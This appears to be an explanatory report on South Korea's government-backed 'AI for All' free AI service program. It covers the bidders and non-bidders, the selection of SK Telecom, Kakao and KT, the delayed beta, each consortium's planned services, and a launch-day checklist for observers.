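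남 mentions concern that combining several models would be a considerable technical and operational burden. A company has to test each model, keep its answers consistent with the others' and repeat much of the work when a developer releases a new version. The four months before the launch left little time for this.

### Why Naver stayed out

Naver was the most prominent company not to apply. It runs South Korea's largest mobile platform and has its own foundation model, HyperCLOVA X. An official at its cloud subsidiary, Naver Cloud, told 이 that after an internal review the company had decided "to focus on projects currently in progress". These include a cloud system for the shipbuilder HD Korea Shipbuilding & Offshore Engineering and a military AI project with Korea University.

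Nam adds reasons that Naver did not give publicly. Naver reportedly worried about the tight schedule and the requirement to use other companies' models, and expected too little return on its investment. It also already offers free AI on its own platforms, and a second free service could have drawn users away from them.

Another possible reason is Naver's elimination from the model competition in January. Nam reports that the problem was the independence of HyperCLOVA X's data, and that the decision made the market doubt Naver's AI. A second defeat could have made those doubts worse.

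The January decision may also have had a more practical effect. Naver, unlike Motif, lost because of the independence criteria, which AI for All also uses. If HyperCLOVA X did not qualify, Naver would have had to run at least half of the service on another company's model, which a company with its own model to promote would probably not want to do. This is a guess, since Naver has not cited this reason and could have bid with a newer model that met the criteria. It would explain why the quota was a bigger obstacle for Naver than for SK Telecom, whose own model was still in the competition.

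### Why six companies bid when officials expected ten

Lee Jong-geun, the ministry official, told the July briefing that he expected around ten bids and possibly more. He based this on meetings in which most companies had shown strong interest. Bidding was a much bigger commitment than attending a meeting, because it committed a company to a national launch within months.

Konan Technology, an AI company that the press had named as a candidate, also did not apply. One of its officials told 이 that the company was concentrating on AI agents for businesses and particular industries, and would consider later government projects that fit this strategy.

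Some of the missing bidders took part as partners instead. If LG, Upstage and Motif had each led a bid, and Naver Cloud and Konan had also applied, there would have been 11 bids. There is no evidence that Upstage or Motif planned to lead one, but Lee had counted the companies in the model competition among those interested. Joining KT or Kakao was cheaper for them than leading a bid and probably gave them a better chance of winning.

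The conditions discouraged some companies. 김미정 reported in early August that potential bidders were weighing the schedule, the costs and the effect of the model quota on quality. A large carrier can absorb the cost of unlimited free use more easily than a start-up can.

In July, *AI 기업들 '모두의 AI' 참여 검토…사업 조건 놓고 의견 엇갈려* (김미정, 2026) reported an expectation that AI start-ups would form their own consortia, but this hardly happened. MKD and Xenon bid alone, and many other young companies joined the large consortia. Joining one made sense under the criteria, because a start-up could contribute its special skill without having to prove that it could reach the whole country.

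### The result

The ministry announced on 28 August that it had chosen SK Telecom, Kakao and KT. It listed them in Korean alphabetical order and withheld the scores and ranking at the bidders' request, according to 안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI'에 SKT·카카오·KT 선정…연내 전국민 대상 출시 [상보]*.

The ranking may not stay secret, because the top consortium was due to get twice as many processors as each of the others. Anyone who learns how many processors the winners received can work out which came first. None of the August reports of the result names the top consortium.

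Lee said in July that the ministry would read the proposals before deciding whether to select two winners or three. It chose three, so the public gets a third service, but the second-place company receives half as many processors as it would have with two winners. The ministry has not published its reasons for choosing three.

Han said the three winners earned high marks for proposing many ways to reach the public, along with chatbots, agents and specialised services developed with start-ups. In this statement, Han did not distinguish among the winners or explain what ESTsoft and Xenon lacked.

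The bidders had an understandable reason to want the scores kept secret, since Naver's elimination had damaged its reputation. But the secrecy makes the decision hard to assess from outside. For instance, the matching bonus could have decided the result if ESTsoft lost by two points, but not if it lost by 30. The scores would also have shown how much the evaluators trusted each winner's plan for quality, which would be useful to know when the services open.

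The August reports contain no complaint from ESTsoft, Xenon or MKD. This is only weak evidence that the companies accepted the result as fair, because most of the reports appeared within hours of the announcement. A losing company also has good reason to keep quiet if it hopes to join one of the platforms later or bid for other government projects.

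## From agreement to launch: the September beta and what followed

The winners were selected on 28 August, and agreements were due in early September. The call scheduled a beta, a trial version that people use before the official release, for September, which gave the winners 33 days from selection to the end of that month. The public launch was due in December.

The call did not specify the form of the beta. Lee, the ministry official, told the July briefing that a company that was ready could open its beta to everyone in September, while others could start with a small group and widen it in stages. Each company was to work out what suited a December launch and discuss it with the ministry, 안 reported. Lee thought the tight schedule was feasible because the companies were building on finished models. That is a good reason for the chatbot but a weaker one for the public-service agent, because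 a finished model does not speed up identity checks or negotiations over government systems.

| Date in 2026 | July plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | Companies sign agreements | The consortia present their plans on 4 September; no signing date reported |
| September | Beta begins | No beta; all three consortia aim for October |
| 16 October | | Date set for the government's first inspection; closed testing begins |
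| 1 December | | The beta is still open only to people connected with the services |
| 2 December | | The ministry announces a joint launch on 15 December |
| December | Public launch | Planned for 15 December |

### Why the beta moved to October

By the day it won, SK Telecom no longer planned a September beta. Its plan of 28 August, which 안 and 정 reported, put the beta in October. At the meeting on 4 September, Kakao also gave mid-October as the date for its beta. KT planned to start internal checks of its service for the Daum portal in late September or early October, and warned that its beta could be delayed further.

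No official has explained publicly why the beta missed its September date. According to 김미정, the government and the companies wanted at the meeting to verify security and stability first, and put off choosing testers and exact dates until those checks had progressed. The one-week extension of the call explains little of the delay, since the ministry still chose the winners in August as planned. The most likely reason is that the companies had less ready than the timetable required, since they were still presenting their services as prototype videos on 4 September.

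김 (2026) reported in *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는* that the 16 October inspection would be private and cover both the beta services and how the companies ran them. The government has not published a result. 유선희 reported that closed testing also began on 16 October, and that the first testers included staff from consortium companies and public bodies.

A closed test met the requirement as Lee had described it, but starting in October missed the September date. The published reports mention no fine, warning or loss of processors. A penalty would have been awkward because the ministry had hosted the meeting where the companies presented their October plans. With a fixed launch date, starting on 16 October instead of 30 September cut the testing period from 76 days to 60.

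### What the closed test can reveal

The test was meant to check user experience and stability, and SK Telecom also planned to check the quality of answers. Neither the ministry nor the companies have published the number of testers, an error rate, a response time or a list of faults. The only performance figure is still the 90% that Bae, the science minister, gave the cabinet.

According to 김동원, by 1 December the ministry also had a red team, which deliberately tries to make a service fail or misbehave, and was setting up another team to respond to public feedback. A red team is useful because ordinary testers rarely try to trick an agent into revealing someone else's records. The red team's findings are not public either.

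Even a test with no failures would leave the true failure rate uncertain. Suppose 1,000 testers each gave an agent ten tasks and nothing went wrong. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. With five million tasks a month, that would be about 1,500 failures. The calculation also assumes that testers behave like the public. Employees of a telecom company probably phrase requests more clearly than an 80-year-old who has never used a chatbot, so the real rate could be higher.

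The companies seem to have skipped the gradual widening that Lee suggested. If the beta stays closed until the 15 December launch, the services will get their first public users and their first heavy traffic on the same day. SK Telecom and Kakao each want five million monthly users by the end of the year, and KT was considering a target of up to five million. To reach five million in the 17 days from launch, a service would need to add about 290,000 users a day.

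The companies have a strong reason to pursue those numbers. According to a 4 September headline listed with 김미정's report, the government will give more processors to services with more users, so the initial division of the 512 B200s may not last. But a company that attracts many users before it gets more processors could disappoint many of them on their first visit. Launching all three services together adds to the risk, since people who find one overloaded may try the others. Opening each service to perhaps 100,000 volunteers in November would have revealed some of these problems while affecting fewer people.

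### The three services as announced

The ministry chose 모두의 AI, the program's own name, as the shared brand after all three companies preferred it to the alternatives. 김 reported that each service will show the brand beside its own name. The table combines the December names with the plans the companies described between August and November.

| | SK Telecom | KT | Kakao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 에이닷올 | 이음큐브 | 톡톡박사 |
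| Main access | Calls, texts, app and web | App, web, Daum, partners' sites and television | KakaoTalk, web and phone |
| Planned models | A.X K2, Solar, Motif, K-EXAONE | Mi:dm, Solar, Motif, Lucia, Varco | Kanana, K-EXAONE |
| Planned public services | 83 kinds of certificate; finding support programs and starting applications | Finding benefits and help with applications | Issuing and submitting documents; applications |
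| Uncertain or later | Which task-performing agents are ready | Which public services are connected | Specialised agents mainly from 2027 |

김's account of the 2 December announcement names no model or connected government system for any of the three. The models and public services in the table are therefore plans, and some may be missing on the first day. 송 reported that Bae told the cabinet the government's own AI services would join AI for All gradually, so the 31 planned for 2026 may not all be available at launch.

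#### SK Telecom

SK Telecom's phone service will have a dedicated number, and the company is preparing to open it to customers of other carriers, according to 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 국민 AI, 10월 예고편 나온다…'모두의 AI' 베타 첫선*.

Yoon Hyun-sang, who is responsible for planning SK Telecom's A. (에이닷) AI service, explained at a seminar on 14 October how the company's calling agent would book a restaurant. The user picks a restaurant, and the agent calls it from the user's number. It introduces itself as an AI acting for the user, then asks about the time and the size of the party. It can also ask about parking or whether a dog may come, which an online booking system might not cover.

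This could help individual users but burden the businesses that receive the calls. If 200 people ask which clinic has the shortest queue on a Sunday night, the nearest clinic could get 200 calls from software. SK Telecom could avoid most of them by reusing a recent answer, though waiting times go out of date within minutes.

In mid-October, SK Telecom was still developing the calling agent and its other agents that carry out tasks. The company was also examining problems with identity checks, security and payments. It plans to ask users for consent again before a booking or payment and is considering separate authentication for payments. Its December plan includes a chatbot, a public-service assistant and "some" of these agents, but does not specify which.

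The certificates are the most concrete promise for public services, although 최 and 윤 still described them as in development on 26 November. They may be hard to offer by phone alone, because the people who most need a phone service may not have the PASS app for the identity check. Finding a support program and starting an application depend on the talks with other ministries, and no report confirms that the talks have produced a working link.

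#### KT

KT's descriptions of its service varied within a week in October. On 7 October, *말 한마디면 알아서 척척"…KT ‘모두의 AI’ 12월 출격* (박, 2026) described an AI that would find and compare information, then connect the user to bookings and applications. *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도* (안, 2026) reported from the consortium's progress meeting on 12 October that the early service would concentrate on answering questions about topics such as the weather, shares and well-known people. At the meeting, Daum's chief executive, Lee Geon-su, said the time was short but the group had done well to reach the beta.

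The two accounts are consistent if the applications come later. In the meantime, the shopping function does more than an ordinary chatbot. Someone looking for a window air conditioner on Danawa can open the AI, which asks about the window and then compares the prices and power consumption of products for sale. KT is also preparing alerts on the property site Zigbang about new listings and sale prices for flats that interest the user.

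KT also promised personalised reminders for December. In its example, the AI warns a self-employed delivery worker that his vehicle inspection is due, finds a nearby test centre and helps him book. It is unclear whether the AI gets the date from an official record, which would require a government connection, or from the worker himself, which would make the feature closer to a calendar. Image and 3D generation, using technology from NC AI, is also due in December.

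The public-service agent is the hardest required function to find in KT's plans. The company intends to suggest benefits based on a user's age, home and stage of life and to help with applications, but the reports don't name any government system it has connected. The 2 December announcement focuses on property, shopping and television, none of which would satisfy the requirement.

Between August and the end of September, KT added Saltlux's Lucia and NC AI's Varco to its range of models, giving work to two developers that were missing from the earlier plan. KT is building a "token factory" to send each task to a suitable model, and hopes to use tokens at least 20% more efficiently. It has not disclosed how it will divide the work among the five families of models.

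#### Kakao

People will open 톡톡박사 from the friends tab or chat list in KakaoTalk and talk to a character called 복심이. The service runs as a web page, so it can also work on a computer or inside another company's product. Kim Se-woong, a Kakao vice president, said in October that the same system could even run behind Government24. This design strengthens Kakao's case that it has built a separate service rather than another KakaoTalk function.

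Kakao wants to let users find a suitable public program, verify their identity, and have documents issued and submitted in one conversation. If a user stops halfway, Kakao may remind her by KakaoTalk or text message to finish. Kim's stated aim is to continue until the user receives the document or scholarship. The existing 국민비서 pilot gives Kakao a head start with certificates, but the December announcement does not confirm which of the pilot's functions will carry over.

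Kakao promised only basic agent functions by the end of 2026, with the main rollout of finance and other specialised agents starting in 2027. If the call required the specialised service in December, Kakao will not meet that requirement. In August, Kakao also promised a "lite" version of a phone AI with LG Uplus by the end of the year. 김's account of the December announcement does not mention the lite version, so it could arrive after the main launch.

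### A checklist for launch day

Anyone with a phone could check much of this on 15 December. An observer with no connection to the companies should put the same requests to all three services. Repeating the tests a week later would help, because a queue on the first morning may only mean that the service is popular. The government was still considering vouchers on 1 December, according to 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026), and these could change the result of the fee check.

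| Check | Test | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | Sign in with an ordinary account, using a different carrier's phone for SK Telecom and KT | The service opens without an invitation |
| Separate service | Look for the shared brand, the service's own name and its terms of use | All three are easy to find |
| No fee | Ask ordinary questions without entering payment details; check the cost of calls and texts | No charge |
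| No usage limit | Ask 100 short questions in one day | No demand to stop or pay |
| Chatbot | Ask for a fact, a current news item and a formal letter | A correct fact, a current source and a usable letter |
| Certificate | Request a copy of your own resident registration | The service issues it after checking your identity |
| Eligibility | Describe one person who qualifies for a benefit and one who does not | Both answers are right, with the conditions explained |
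| Application | Apply for a benefit you actually want | The agent shows the form, waits for approval and returns the office's receipt |
| Specialised agent | Look for the speciality the company promised | It works, or the company gives a date |
| Data choice | Refuse to let the company use your conversations for improvement | The free functions still work |
| Korean models | Look for each model's share of the output | The company or NIPA publishes the shares and the unit |
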